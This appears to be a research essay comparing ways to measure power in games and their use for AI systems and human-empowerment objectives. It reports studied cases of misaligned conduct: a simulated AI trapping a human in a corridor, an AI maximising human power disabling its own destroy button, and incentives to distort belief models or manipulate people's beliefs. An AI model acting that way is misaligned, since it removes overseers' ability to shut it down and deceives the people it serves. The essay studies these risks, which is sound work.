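The firms' problem is a small example of a *partition function game*, in which a coalition's earnings depend on how everyone outside it is grouped. Economists who study these games often look for the *core*, the set of ways to divide the total that no coalition would reject by leaving. Whether an equal split among the three firms is in the core depends on what a firm expects the other two to do if it leaves. (Two firms leaving together would earn 1/9 against a competitor, less than their combined share of 1/6, so only a single firm might be tempted.)

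John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern assumed that a coalition expects the worst from outsiders. A firm that leaves then expects a profit of 0, less than the 1/12 it gets by staying, so it stays. Kóczy, in *The Core in Normal Form Games*, calls this excessive pessimism, because outsiders would have to hurt the coalition even against their own interests. Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens proposed that outsiders split up and each play a best response. The firm then expects 1/16 and still stays. Sergiu Hart and Mordecai Kurz instead considered outsiders who form a single coalition. The firm then expects 1/9, so it leaves.

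A firm may also be unsure how the others will group themselves. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, let a coalition assign a probability to each way the outsiders might do so. They show that in a three-player game of this kind, a lone player who would gain by leaving if the others merged will still stay if that merger is unlikely enough. If one of the three firms thinks the other two will merge with probability *h*, it expects (1 − *h*)/16 + *h*/9 from leaving, which is greater than the 1/12 it gets by staying only when *h* is greater than 3/7. A more cautious firm might consider only the worst outcomes, as in Kóczy (2019), *The risk-based core for cooperative games with uncertainty*. If it averaged over the worst quarter of cases, it would leave only when *h* was greater than 6/7.

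Another approach is to work out what the outsiders would do. After one firm leaves, the other two earn 1/9 together, or 1/18 each, if they stay merged, but 1/16 each if they split up. The merger would probably not last, so the figure of 1/9 for the firm that left is too optimistic.

Optimism is sometimes justified, though. Kóczy (2002), in *A Note on Funaki and Yamato's Tragedy of the Commons*, applies the same kind of check to four fishermen who share a fishing ground. In his example, each earns 0.159 if they all cooperate. A fisherman who leaves earns 0.209 if the other three stay together, but only 0.056 if everybody fishes separately. The three who remain together earn 0.070 each. If a second fisherman left, he would earn 0.098 as long as the last two stayed together. But those two would earn only 0.049 each, and could get 0.056 by separating. The second fisherman would then also get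 0.056, which is less than the 0.070 he earned before leaving. The three therefore stay together, so the first fisherman was right to expect 0.209.

Funaki and Yamato had found that pessimistic fishermen could avoid overfishing, but groups of four or more optimistic ones could not. Kóczy considers only what the remaining fishermen have reason to do, so his conclusions depend much less on optimism or pessimism and more on the details of the fishery.

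### Whether anyone who can speak is all-powerful

Suppose a prisoner asks her guards to release her and make her president. In the best case, they unlock her cell and everyone else in the country helps put her in office. Her best-case power is therefore close to the actual president's. She doesn't even need to ask, because the calculation assumes that others do whatever would suit her, so a sleeping baby would score about as high. When other people can do nearly everything that matters, the measure mostly reflects what they could do together and hardly depends on whose power the analyst is measuring.

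This objection is serious, and it also makes the upper bound less useful for AI systems. The bound of 0.8 was informative because the operator had only two options. If an analyst includes everything people are able to do, even a chess program gets a very high bound, since people could in principle devote themselves to its goals. The bound is still correct, but it is nearly as high for a harmless system as for a dangerous one.

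*A Broad Definition of Agential Power* (2018) says that agents have power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. This would exclude the prisoner, because she can't determine whether the guards let her out. The minister has more control over whether the mine closes, but not complete control, since his officials might rebel.

### Who gets the credit for joint achievements

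Under the best-case measure, each participant also gets full credit for what a group does. In another of Abizadeh's examples, three assassins push a car over a cliff with their victim in the boot. Any two of them could do it, but none could do it alone. In the best case, each assassin has the full power to kill the victim, and so does a small child nearby who couldn't help move the car.

Abizadeh gives partial credit instead. An assassin has some power with the others if he is a necessary member of a group that could do the job. Each assassin is necessary to two of the three possible pairs, and no group needs the child. The *Shapley value*, a standard way of dividing a group's gains, can measure this power. Here, each participant's value is the probability that, if everyone arrived in a random order, his or her arrival would first make success possible. That is always the second assassin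 to arrive, so each assassin gets 1/3 and the child gets 0.

The shares now add up to 1, but they measure how much each participant contributes, which can be very different from how much they control. A surgeon and an anaesthetist who are both essential to an operation get equal shares, even if the surgeon alone decides whether it goes ahead.

### Counting only help the agent could obtain

A better reply to both objections is to count help only if the agent could obtain it at a stated cost. The cost might be money, time, computing resources or favours. The measure becomes

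$$\mathbb{E}_{r \sim D}\left[\max_{a \in A}\;\max_{b \in H_k}\; r(a,b)\right]$$

where $H_k$ contains only the behaviour that the agent could get from others by spending at most *k*. Raising *k* can add to this set but never shrink it, so the figure rises or stays the same. If the agent could obtain any behaviour at some price, the figure eventually reaches best-case power.

This separates the president from the prisoner, because the president can get thousands of people to act with a signature, while the prisoner could never afford to pay them all. The godfather ranks even higher, since his henchmen help him for free. A joint achievement counts towards an agent's power only if the agent had the means to recruit the other participants, so the child on the cliff gets no credit unless he could recruit two of the assassins.

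In the operator example, suppose the operator refuses plain requests but approves any request that comes with a security report, which takes 20 hours of computing time to write. The AI's power is 0.4 if the limit is below 20 hours and 0.8 otherwise. Reporting both figures and the 20-hour threshold is more informative than reporting 0.8 alone, though an analyst would have to update the threshold if the AI learned to write reports faster.

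The difficulty is finding out what others would want in return for their help. The analyst now needs to know how people respond to requests and offers, which she could ignore when calculating the best case. What the helpers want may also depend on what they expect of one another. Suppose one of the three firms offers to pay the other two to shut down, so that it can earn 1/4. If each accepts the 1/16 it would earn by competing, the firm pays 1/8 and keeps 1/8, twice what it would have earned otherwise. But each of the others may notice that if it refused while the other accepted, it would be one of only two sellers and earn 1/9. If both demand 1/9, the firm has to pay 2/9 and keeps only 1/36, less than the 1/16 it would earn by competing.

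## The equilibrium view: power when everyone pursues their own goals

A homeowner wants to build an extension. Her builder will do the work if she pays him enough, her neighbour will object if the new wall blocks his light, and the planning officer will approve any drawing that follows the rules. None of them is out to help her or to stop her, so she can work out what she can build by asking what each of them wants and what they will do as a result. The equilibrium view applies the same reasoning to power in general. Other agents rarely aim just to help or to obstruct, so the analyst should base assumptions about them on their own incentives.

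The three firms from the last section show why this view is attractive. The worst-case and best-case figures both assume that a firm's rivals give up profit, whereas the figure of 1/16 assumes that every firm plays a best response. The prediction that all three compete is also more stable, because it is a Nash equilibrium and so no firm can gain by deviating from it alone. If everyone instead expected two of the firms to shut down, either of those two could make money by staying open.

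Some researchers who study political institutions already measure power from equilibria. *The Strategic Power Index* (Schmidtchen and Steunenberg, 2002) bases its index on the average distance between a player's ideal policy and the equilibrium policy. *A Generalized Measure of Bargaining Power, with an Application to EU Law-Making* (Görlach and Motz, 2023) instead measures how much the outcome would change if a player's preferences changed, which is closer to influence than to power.

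### POWER in a game with several players

Stavrianos and Turner define POWER for a *Bayesian game*, in which players may be unsure of one another's goals. Each player *i* has a type, $t_i$, which determines that player's goal. The types are drawn from a joint probability distribution that everyone knows. The types may be correlated, in which case a player's own goal is evidence about the others' goals. The players then act without seeing one another's choices, and player *i* receives a reward $r_i(t_i, a)$, where *a* lists everyone's actions. A strategy $\sigma_i$ specifies how player *i* acts for each type, which may include choosing actions at random.

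Suppose player *i* knows its own type and is considering the action $a_i$. Its expected reward is

$$f_i(t_i, a_i, \sigma_{-i}) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_i(t_i, a)\right]$$

where $\sigma_{-i}$ means the strategies of everyone except *i*. The average covers the types the others might have, given $t_i$, and any randomness in how they act. Player *i*'s POWER under the strategy profile σ is then

$$\text{POWER}(i, \sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\left[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i, a_i, \sigma_{-i})\right]$$

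The analyst fixes a strategy profile, finds the measured agent's best response for each of its possible goals, and averages the results. The agent's own strategy is part of the profile but has no effect on its POWER, because the formula replaces it with a best response.

An analyst can calculate POWER for any strategy profile. In the operator example, the operator's strategy is a rule for handling requests, and 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5 are the AI's POWER under three such rules. The analyst could base the rule on a theory, records of past decisions or a guess. *Equilibrium power* is POWER when the profile is a Nash equilibrium. It then equals what the agent can expect to get, because the agent is already playing a best response.

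### The power-scarcity theorem

Stavrianos and Turner's theorem concerns constant-sum games. If the rewards total *c* whatever the players' types and actions, then for any strategy profile σ,

$$\sum_i \text{POWER}(i, \sigma) \geq c$$

and the two sides are equal exactly when σ is a Nash equilibrium.

The proof begins with one player and one type. The best of several values is at least as high as any average of them, so

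$$\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i, a_i, \sigma_{-i}) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{a_i \sim \sigma_i(t_i)}\left[f_i(t_i, a_i, \sigma_{-i})\right]$$

The right-hand side is what the player expects from following its own strategy. Averaging over the player's types turns the left-hand side into its POWER and the right-hand side into its expected reward. Adding up over all the players then gives

$$\sum_i \text{POWER}(i, \sigma) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i r_i(t_i, a)\right] = c$$

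The two sides are equal only if no player could do better by changing its own strategy. That means every player is playing a best response for every type, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

We can check this with matching pennies, where the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, so *c* is 0. If Ann and Ben both play heads, Ann wins, and her POWER is 1. Ben could have won by playing tails, so his POWER is also 1, and the total is 2. If both toss their coins, neither can do better than 0 on average, and the total is 0. If Ben tosses his coin but Ann plays heads three times out of four, Ben's POWER is 0.5, because he could average that by always playing tails. Ann's is 0, because she can't gain anything against a fair toss, so the total is 0.5.

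Turner writes in the comments that he didn't believe the theorem at first, because he expected total POWER in these games to be constant. The total can exceed *c* because each player's POWER is calculated with the other players' strategies held fixed. When two beginners play chess, either could easily win against the moves the other is going to make, but they can't both win the same game.

Game theorists already had a name for the excess. Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *ApproxED*, define a player's regret as the most that player could gain by changing only their own strategy. *Exploitability* is the sum of all the players' regrets. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. This leads to a relationship that holds in every game, whether or not it is constant-sum:

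$$\text{total POWER} = \text{total expected reward} + \text{exploitability}$$

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' expected rewards sum to zero, so total POWER equals exploitability. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) defines exploitability for these games as the sum of the two players' best-response values, which is also their total POWER.

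If any type of one player can occur alongside any type of another, the theorem's condition allows each player only one goal, so there is nothing to average over. If a player's reward changed with their type, the total would change too, which the condition forbids. Players can have several goals only if their types are linked, for example if Ben wants the coins to differ whenever Ann wants them to match, and to match whenever she wants them to differ. In a two-player game, each would then know what the other wanted. But the same proof works if a player's reward can depend on everyone's types, and this version covers an opponent who wants to thwart an agent without knowing its goal.

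### Whether power becomes scarce as players improve

Stavrianos and Turner take the theorem to suggest that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and stop missing opportunities. In a comment on the post, Daniel Kokotajlo objected to the implication that a group has more power the worse its members play. He suggested defining "useful power" as a player's share of the total. Turner replied that this would make a varying quantity look constant, and that total POWER falls because better play leaves opponents less to exploit. Turner seems right about this, but the total is easy to misread as the amount the players can win together. When Ann and Ben both play heads, their total POWER is 2, but their combined winnings can never exceed 0.

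The lesson also depends on whether "improve" means winning more against the current opponent or becoming harder to exploit. Suppose Ann tosses her coin and Ben always plays heads. Her POWER is 1 and his is 0. Ann notices his habit and starts always playing heads too, which raises her average winnings from 0 to 1. But this makes her predictable, so Ben's POWER rises to 1 and the total rises from 1 to 2. Players who keep learning in this way may never settle on fixed strategies. Martin and Sandholm describe a simple game with a single equilibrium in which two players, each adjusting in whatever direction currently helps them, circle the equilibrium forever.

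Outside constant-sum games, total expected reward can change as well as exploitability. In the earlier example of two colleagues choosing between old and new software, both get 0 if only one has switched. She could get 1 by switching back, and her colleague could get 2 by joining her, so their total POWER is 3. The total rises to 4 if he joins her and falls to 2 if she switches back, though both outcomes are equilibria in which neither is making a mistake.

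The three firms' total POWER falls when they start to compete, although their game isn't constant-sum either. If they share the monopoly output, each produces 1/6 and earns 1/12. Any one of them could earn 1/9 by raising its output to 1/3 while the others kept producing 1/6, so their total POWER is 1/3. Once all three compete and play best responses, their total POWER is 3/16.

When a commenter asked whether scarcity holds beyond constant-sum games, Stavrianos called it a conjecture. He hoped to make it depend on how similar the players' rewards are. His follow-up measures this by taking the highest total reward the players could achieve together, then subtracting what the total would be if each could have their own favourite outcome:

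$$\max_a \sum_i r_i(a) \;-\; \sum_i \max_a r_i(a)$$

The result is 0 if one outcome is best for everybody, and negative otherwise. It is 4 − 4 = 0 for the two colleagues, 0 − 2 = −2 for matching pennies and 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2 for the firms. *Measuring Conflict and Power in Strategic Settings* (Rossi, 2009) had earlier proposed an index of conflict that runs from 0 for common-interest games to 1 for what it calls full conflict.

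The follow-up left open the connection between similarity and POWER. The colleagues' example suggests that similarity alone doesn't determine total POWER. Their interests are as similar as this measure allows, yet their total POWER is 2 in one equilibrium and 4 in the other. A general law of scarcity would also have to account for which equilibrium the players reach.

Stavrianos thought a general result would be a reason to expect an AI system to compete with people for power if its goals had little to do with ours. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that such inferences are incomplete, because power may help with many of an agent's goals without the agent being willing to pursue it at others' expense. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people,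 fairness and the law. In a game-theoretic model, concerns like these belong in the player's rewards, and including them can make the game much less like a constant-sum one. A theorem about how POWER adds up can't establish whether an AI system has such concerns.

### When there is more than one equilibrium

The main difficulty with equilibrium power is that many games have several equilibria. The operator example shows how much this can matter. Suppose first that the operator wants the AI to fail. The operator would refuse any requests from the AI, so in equilibrium the AI works alone and its power is 0.4, the same as its worst-case power.

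Now suppose the operator wants the AI to achieve its goal but doesn't know what that goal is. In one equilibrium, the AI makes requests and the operator approves them. Neither could do better by changing strategy alone. The AI's power in this equilibrium is 0.8.

In another equilibrium, the operator would refuse any request, so the AI works alone. The AI has no reason to make a request that would be refused, and the operator loses nothing by having this rule because the AI never makes a request. The equilibrium is *weak* because the operator would do equally well with a different rule. The AI's power is again 0.4, so an operator who shares all of the AI's goals can leave it with the same power as one who opposes them all. If the operator could see the AI's goal, there would be two more equilibria. The AI's power would be 0.7 if the operator approved requests only for goal 1, and 0.5 if the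 operator approved them only for goal 2.

An analyst might reject the refusing equilibrium because it depends on the operator refusing a request that the AI never makes. If the AI made one by accident, an operator who shared its goals would do better to approve it. This objection seems reasonable here, but it doesn't rule out the equilibrium in which both colleagues keep the old software, because each would do worse by switching alone.

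*Mapping Power Relations* (De Luca, 2025) excludes an equilibrium if another would make some player better off and nobody worse off. This rule picks 0.8 for the operator example and has both colleagues switch. De Luca proves that, under this rule, a player gets the highest payoff the game allows if everyone adopts that player's payoffs. The rule is the condition that was missing from Stavrianos and Turner's suspicion about players with identical rewards. But it rules out coordination failures, in which people get stuck in an arrangement that is bad for all of them. These happen often in practice, and the rule will overstate the power of agents who suffer from them.

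De Luca's rule doesn't always pick a single equilibrium either. In Chicken, either driver could be the one who swerves, and each prefers the equilibrium in which the other does. In two-player games like this, De Luca averages over the equilibria that remain. But an average can hide a bad equilibrium. *Power Allocation Games on Signed Networks* (2025) models countries that divide their strength between supporting friends and attacking enemies. One of its examples has six countries and two equilibria, and countries 5 and 6 are in danger in one of the equilibria. Someone responsible for country 5's safety would want to know about that equilibrium, even if the average looked reassuring.

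It is usually better to report the lowest and highest equilibrium figures, along with the behaviour that produces each. In the operator example, the analyst would report 0.4 if requests are refused and 0.8 if they are approved. Edouard Harris avoids choosing between equilibria by fixing one agent's behaviour first and letting the other respond.

### When the operator shares only some of the AI's goals

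The equilibrium view is meant for agents whose interests partly overlap, so a fairer test is an operator who wants the AI to achieve goal 1 but to fail at goal 2, and can't tell which goal it has. If the AI makes requests whatever its goal, approving them raises its chance of success by 0.8 on goal 1, which the operator likes, and by 0.5 on goal 2, which the operator dislikes. With equal weight on the goals, the benefit is larger. The operator approves, and the AI's power is 0.8. (The equilibrium with no requests still exists, and still gives 0.4.)

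Now suppose everyone knows that goal 1 has a probability of only 0.3. Approving every request would now do the operator more harm than good, because 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 is less than 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. In the best equilibrium for the AI, the operator approves requests with probability 0.6. An AI with goal 1 always asks and succeeds with probability 0.58. An AI with goal 2 gets 0.5 whether it asks or not, and it asks about 69% of the time, which makes the operator indifferent between approving and refusing. The AI's power is 0.3 × 0.58 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.524. It would be 0.76 if the operator still approved every request.

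So the weights on the AI's goals determine both how much each goal counts towards its power and how far the operator trusts it. An analyst may want to include many unlikely goals to measure a general ability. But if she puts those weights into the game, the operator responds as though the AI might really have such goals, and she measures the AI's power with an operator who is more suspicious than the real one. To avoid this, she can calculate the operator's behaviour using realistic beliefs, hold it fixed, and then average the AI's best results over a wider range of goals. Stavrianos and Turner's definition allows this as long as she treats the operator's behaviour as given, since the profile need not be an equilibrium of the game with the wider range of goals.

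Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler argue that a measure of power should exclude preferences, because a measure based on strategic behaviour can't tell us about power as a "generic ability". *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* calls their exclusion of a player's own preferences dogmatic. POWER avoids part of this dispute because it averages over the measured agent's goals instead of relying on one set of preferences. Equilibrium power still depends on what the other players want, as it must if it is to measure what an agent can do among them.

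### Working out what the others will do

The commenter adamShimi first thought the post's theorem formalised the obvious point that if one player in a constant-sum game does better, the others must have less room to get what they want. Turner explained in reply how he had reached the definition after giving up his first, worst-case idea. He was excited to have proved an intuitive claim using the same notion of power as in his single-agent results.

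After this reply, adamShimi raised his objection about having to infer the others' strategies. He noticed that using Nash equilibria partly deals with the problem, and Turner did not return to it in the thread. The solution does seem only partial, because someone who assumes equilibrium no longer has to guess what the others will do, but she has to know what they want, what they know about one another and which equilibrium they will reach. In *Strategic Power Revisited*, Napel and Widgrén note a similar complaint about studies of political institutions, that equilibrium analysis typically assumes information nobody has.

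This information is even harder to get for AI systems. Turner's own copy of the post now begins with a warning that treating reward functions as specifying goals is a misconception. In his view, rewards shape a system during training, but the trained system needn't be trying to get them. If he is right, an analyst could have a complete record of how developers trained an AI system, including every reward they used, and still not know which payoffs to give it in the game.

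Even if the payoffs are correct, the players may not reach an equilibrium. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) separately measures whether the joint actions of a group of language-model agents form a Nash equilibrium and, if they do, which one, for example a green transition or a tragedy of the commons. In the operator example, a pair that always reached the equilibrium with no requests would score perfectly on the first measurement, but an analyst who assumed the other equilibrium would still report the AI's power as twice what it was.

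## The predictive view: power given how others are expected to behave

An equilibrium describes what an operator with known aims would do if everybody chose well. The company could also look at what its operator actually does. Suppose operators must refuse every request under the company's manual, but last month's records show that this operator approved 20% of requests in the morning and 80% in the afternoon, when the queue was long. An analyst who relies on the manual puts the AI's power at 0.4. If the AI makes its requests at random times, half are approved on average, and its power is 0.5. But if it knows the pattern and loses nothing by waiting, it will ask in the afternoon. It then achieves goal 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 and goal 2 with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60, so its power is 0.67, which is above the company's threshold of 0.6.

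On the predictive view, the analyst should use the best available forecast of how others will behave. *Predicted power* is

$$\mathbb{E}_{r \sim D}\left[\max_{a \in A}\;\mathbb{E}_{b \sim p(\cdot \mid a)}\; r(a,b)\right]$$

where $p(b \mid a)$ is the forecast probability that the others do *b* if the measured agent does *a*.

If a measure is meant to describe the world, it seems that it should use the behavior we expect from other agents. Assuming an operator who never makes mistakes is of little use to someone who wants to know what an AI system could do next month at a particular company with its current staff. In equilibrium, an operator who wants the AI to fail never approves a request, but a real operator with the same aim may still approve most requests after lunch. Such mistakes matter a great deal because a capable system may find them and wait for them.

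A forecast also requires less knowledge of people's motives. If the records show what people do, the analyst doesn't have to know why the operator approves requests or choose among several equilibria. She can compare the forecast with next month's records and correct it, which she can't do with a claim about the worst that anybody could do.

The forecast has to cover everything the agent might try, including things it has never tried. For example, records of how the operator responded to plain requests are little help in predicting how the operator would respond to unusually persuasive ones.

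### Experiments with a human who never adapts

In a simulation, researchers can make the forecast exact by fixing how one agent behaves. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) do this in *Instrumental convergence* with a human and an AI that move around a grid. Each agent's goal gives a random score between 0 and 1 to every combination of the two agents' positions.

The human first learns the best policy (a rule for what to do in each state) for each goal she might have, while the AI moves at random. This stage represents people before a capable AI exists. The researchers then freeze her policy, and the AI learns the best policy for its own goal against it. They use this order because they expect a powerful AI to learn so much faster than people that human behavior will seem fixed to it. Finally, they calculate how well each agent does from each starting state and average over many pairs of goals.

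The AI's POWER is the familiar kind, a best response to fixed behaviour. The human's is different:

$$\text{POWER}_H(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[V^{\pi_H}_{R_H}(s \mid \gamma, \pi_A) - R_H(s)\right]$$

Here $\pi_H$ is her frozen policy, $\pi_A$ is the policy the AI learned, and *V* is the reward she collects when both follow these policies. She keeps the policy she had before the AI arrived, so *V* measures how well that policy performs with the AI present, not the most reward she could get. If she could adapt to the AI's policy, she would do at least as well.

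The first experiment used a 3-by-3 grid on which the two agents could pass through each other. Each agent could stand on any of the 9 squares, which gives 81 joint states. When the agents' goals were independent, their POWER values correlated at about −0.5 across these states. The AI had the most POWER when it stood in the centre, where it had the most options, and the human had the least POWER when the AI stood there. The human's position made almost no difference to the AI's POWER, apparently because the AI could exploit her fixed policy almost perfectly.

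The researchers then made the goals more alike by giving the AI exactly the human's goal in some draws and an unrelated one in the rest. The correlation between POWER values reached zero when the AI shared the human's goal in about one draw out of five (a correlation between goals of about 0.2). A different way of mixing goals could give a different threshold. The correlation between POWER values measures only whether the human's POWER tends to rise or fall with the AI's, not how much she has, so she isn't necessarily safe when it is zero.

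When the human and the AI always had identical goals, the human's POWER was 0.9139 with her in the centre and the AI in a corner, and 0.9206 with the positions swapped. Her POWER was slightly higher when the more capable AI had the better position, so it includes what the AI does on her behalf in this setup.

A later experiment used a maze of 31 squares, with 961 joint states. With independent goals, the correlation was −0.54 for short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) and −0.32 for far-sighted ones (γ = 0.99). Harris and simonsdsuo then barred the agents from occupying the same square, and both correlations became −0.45. Adjacent short-sighted agents get in each other's way, which lowers both agents' POWER and brings their interests closer together. But a far-sighted AI can stand at the mouth of a dead-end corridor and trap the human inside. The AI's POWER was highest when the human was in the corridor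 and the AI was two steps away from blocking the exit. This pattern emerged quite abruptly once γ rose above 0.9.

These results arise partly because the human's policy is fixed. She doesn't know the AI exists, so she never avoids it, bargains with it or tries to stop it, while the AI knows exactly how she will move. In the maze, a human who understood what the AI was doing might leave the corridor before it arrived. The fixed policy also depends on the AI that the human learned alongside. The researchers always used one that moved at random, and they expect a different choice could change both agents' POWER significantly.

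The human usually cares where the AI stands because her goals score combinations of positions. If they had concerned only her own position, the AI on the 3-by-3 grid could not have affected her.

This is early work in very small worlds. The researchers consider the setup a useful model of an AI far ahead of people, but not of the period leading up to that. The assumption that people would carry on as before in response to a powerful AI is probably wrong, but it is specific, and anyone can replace it with a better one and run the calculation again.

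### Counting reachable goals in bits

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* proposes a measure of people's power that makes room for ordinary human error. The forecast covers the person whose power the AI is measuring as well as everyone around her. For each goal *g* that she might have, the AI estimates the probability *V*(*g*) that she would reach it, given how people tend to behave and what the AI itself is going to do. Her power is then

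$$W = \log_2 \sum_{g} V(g)^{\zeta}$$

where ζ is a number greater than 1, for which the authors suggest 2. A goal here is a set of states that she might want the world to be in, and the AI doesn't need to know which goal she really has.

The logarithm expresses power in bits, so a person who can choose with certainty between two outcomes has log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit of power. Suppose she can choose only between two coin tosses, one leading to outcome A or B and the other to C or D. She can reach any one of the four outcomes with probability 1/2, so her power is log₂(4 × (1/2)²) = 0 bits, the same as if she had no choice and one certain outcome. With an exponent of 1 instead of 2, the coin tosses would also give her 1 bit, so the higher exponent makes reliable options count for more.

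The formula uses what the person would probably achieve, not the best she could achieve. This matters when she has many options. Suppose an AI offers her a menu of *k* items, and she is 20 times as likely to pick the item she wants as any particular other item. Her chance of getting what she wants is 20/(20 + *k* − 1), which falls as the menu grows. With ζ = 2, her power is greatest when the menu has 19 items, at about 2.4 bits. Beyond that, the harm from more mistakes outweighs the benefit of more options. With 19 items she gets the one she wants only 53% of the time, so somebody who disliked mistakes might prefer a shorter menu.

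The measure was tested as an objective for an AI system in a small grid world where a locked door stood between a human and part of the grid. In all five training runs, a robot trained to increase the human's power fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without being told where the human wanted to go.

### Expecting the worst from an AI that means to help

The 2025 version mixes a pessimistic assumption into the forecast. When the AI predicts what the person will do, it assumes that she expects it to take whichever action would be worst for her goal, unless it has committed itself not to. When it scores her power, it uses what it is actually going to do. With one person and one decision, and assuming she chooses without error, the calculation is

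$$a_g = \arg\max_{a}\;\min_{c \in C}\;\Pr(g \mid a, c), \qquad V(g) = \Pr(g \mid a_g, \pi)$$

where $a_g$ is what she does if her goal is *g*, *C* contains the actions the AI hasn't ruled out, and π is the policy it will follow.

The operator example with the roles swapped shows the effect. The AI is going to help whenever the person asks. Counting only her two goals and using ζ = 2, her power depends on what she expects:

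| What she expects from the AI | What she does | Chance of success on goals 1 and 2 | Her power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will refuse | Works alone on both | 0.3 and 0.5 | −1.56 |
| It is as likely to help as to refuse | Asks for help only with goal 1 | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.08 |
| It will help | Asks for help with both | 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.38 |

Under the 2025 rule, she expects the AI to refuse unless it commits to helping. The commitment therefore raises her power by about 1.9 bits, even though the AI would have helped her without it.

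The paper says it assumes the worst to give the AI a reason to make commitments that people can rely on, not "for realism". In one of its examples, an AI can do task A or task B, and a person has two buttons. If the AI responds to the buttons but hasn't labelled them, she presses one at random and gets what she wants half the time, so her power is −1 bit. If the AI ignores her and always does A, her power is 0 bits. If it labels the buttons and commits to following the labels, a fully rational person has 1 bit. An AI that maximised this measure would therefore label the buttons.

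This result may not require the worst-case rule. The same example also includes a person who thinks the AI's permitted actions are equally likely. She still has no reason to prefer either unlabelled button, and her power is still −1 bit.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) drop the rule. They take the model of human behaviour as given, so it could describe people who trust the AI, fear it, or have learned from its past actions. They still score people's power on what the AI will actually do. They also keep the logarithm of summed powers, and derive it from a set of conditions, one of which is that adding a goal nobody can reach should change nothing. Their new version also gives less weight to goals that take longer to reach.

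Predictive measures can still show that commitments are useful. Suppose a single, perfectly rational person thinks that anything the AI hasn't ruled out has some chance of happening. If the AI can bind itself to a policy, and the person's goals don't depend on whether it does, then committing at the start to what it would have done anyway is at least as good as any alternative. It is usually strictly better than staying silent, because the person can plan around the commitment. But under the predictive view, the value of a commitment depends on the behaviour model. In the table, it is worth only 0.3 bits to a person who thought help was as likely as not.

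### When the behaviour model is wrong

Any error in the forecast carries over into the score. Suppose the person with the menu is only 7 times as likely to pick the item she wants as any other item, but the AI believes the figure is 20. It offers her 19 items and calculates that she has 2.4 bits of power. In fact she gets what she wants 28% of the time and has 0.6 bits. She would have had 1 bit with a menu of 6 items, so the AI has left her worse off than it needed to while calculating that she is doing well.

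Errors like this may be systematic. If an AI builds its own model of people and scores higher when the model makes them look capable, training may favour a model that overstates their abilities. Heitzig and Potham call this "wishful thinking" and want independent testers to look for it. They also point out that predictions used to make decisions can change what they predict. For instance, if an AI expects someone to check its work and therefore stops checking it itself, that person may have much more to check than the AI predicted.

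A worst-case figure is safer in this respect because it doesn't depend on a behaviour model. An analyst using the predictive view can reduce the problem by having someone other than the AI build the behaviour model. She can also report how much the score changes if people are somewhat less careful than expected, but this check covers only the errors she has thought of.

### Whether an AI's restraint counts as human power

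A more basic objection applies even if every forecast is correct. Suppose a person wants to go through one of two doors, and an AI could lock either of them but never will. The 2026 measure uses the AI's actual policy, so she has 1 bit of power as long as she heads for the door she wants. She would also have 1 bit if the AI couldn't lock the doors. The measure therefore counts the AI's restraint as part of her power. By the standard of non-domination, the two situations are very different, because only in the first could the AI stop her.

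The 2025 rule partly accounts for this. If the AI hasn't promised to leave the doors alone, the person expects it to lock whichever one she tries. Both choices look hopeless, so she picks at random, and her power is −1 bit. But suppose the most the AI could do was jam a lock so that it opened one time in ten. The right door would still look better to her than the wrong one, so she would go to it and find it working, and her power would be 1 bit. The rule lowers her score when fear of the AI makes her decisions worse, but not merely because she depends on the AI's goodwill.

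A defender of the predictive view could reply that if the AI won't lock the doors, she will get through, just as a motorist gets home because other drivers don't swerve. This seems right for predicting what she will achieve over the next week. It is less convincing over ten years, because the AI's developers might retrain it or somebody might steal it in that time. An AI could acquire the means to lock every door in a city without changing anyone's score, and then all the scores would fall at once if its policy changed.

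The forecast could allow for such a change. If there is a 10% chance that the AI will lock whichever door she wants, she reaches each goal with probability 0.9, and her power is log₂(2 × 0.9²) = 0.70 bits instead of 1. The 2025 and 2026 versions both suggest a similar optional feature, in which the AI would plan as though it had a small chance at each step of breaking down or of turning against human power. This would discourage it from making people too dependent on it. But the size of the chance would matter a lot, and nobody has the records needed to estimate how often benevolent AI systems turn hostile.

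Without that extra, counting the AI's good behaviour as human power can have the awkward consequence that the AI disables its own off switch. Heitzig and Potham analyse an AI that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. People can do more with the AI's help, so destroying it would permanently reduce their power. In most of the paper's cases, people therefore count as having more long-term power when they can't destroy the AI, and the AI disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects people to press the buttons too often or its help makes too much difference to them.

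The authors say it isn't clear that such behaviour is undesirable, since it happens only when it increases total human power. But their measure of human power takes the AI's future helpfulness as given, and people would most want the destroy button in cases where that assumption was wrong.

### Raising the score by changing beliefs

What people achieve depends partly on what they believe about one another, so an AI that maximises predicted human power may have a reason to change those beliefs. The 2025 version includes an example with two people who each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each has a single goal, and their chances of reaching their goals are as follows, with the first person's chance given first:

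| | Second person cooperates | Second person defects |
|---|---|---|
| First person cooperates | 3/4, 3/4 | 1/3, 1 |
| First person defects | 1, 1/3 | 1/6, 1/6 |

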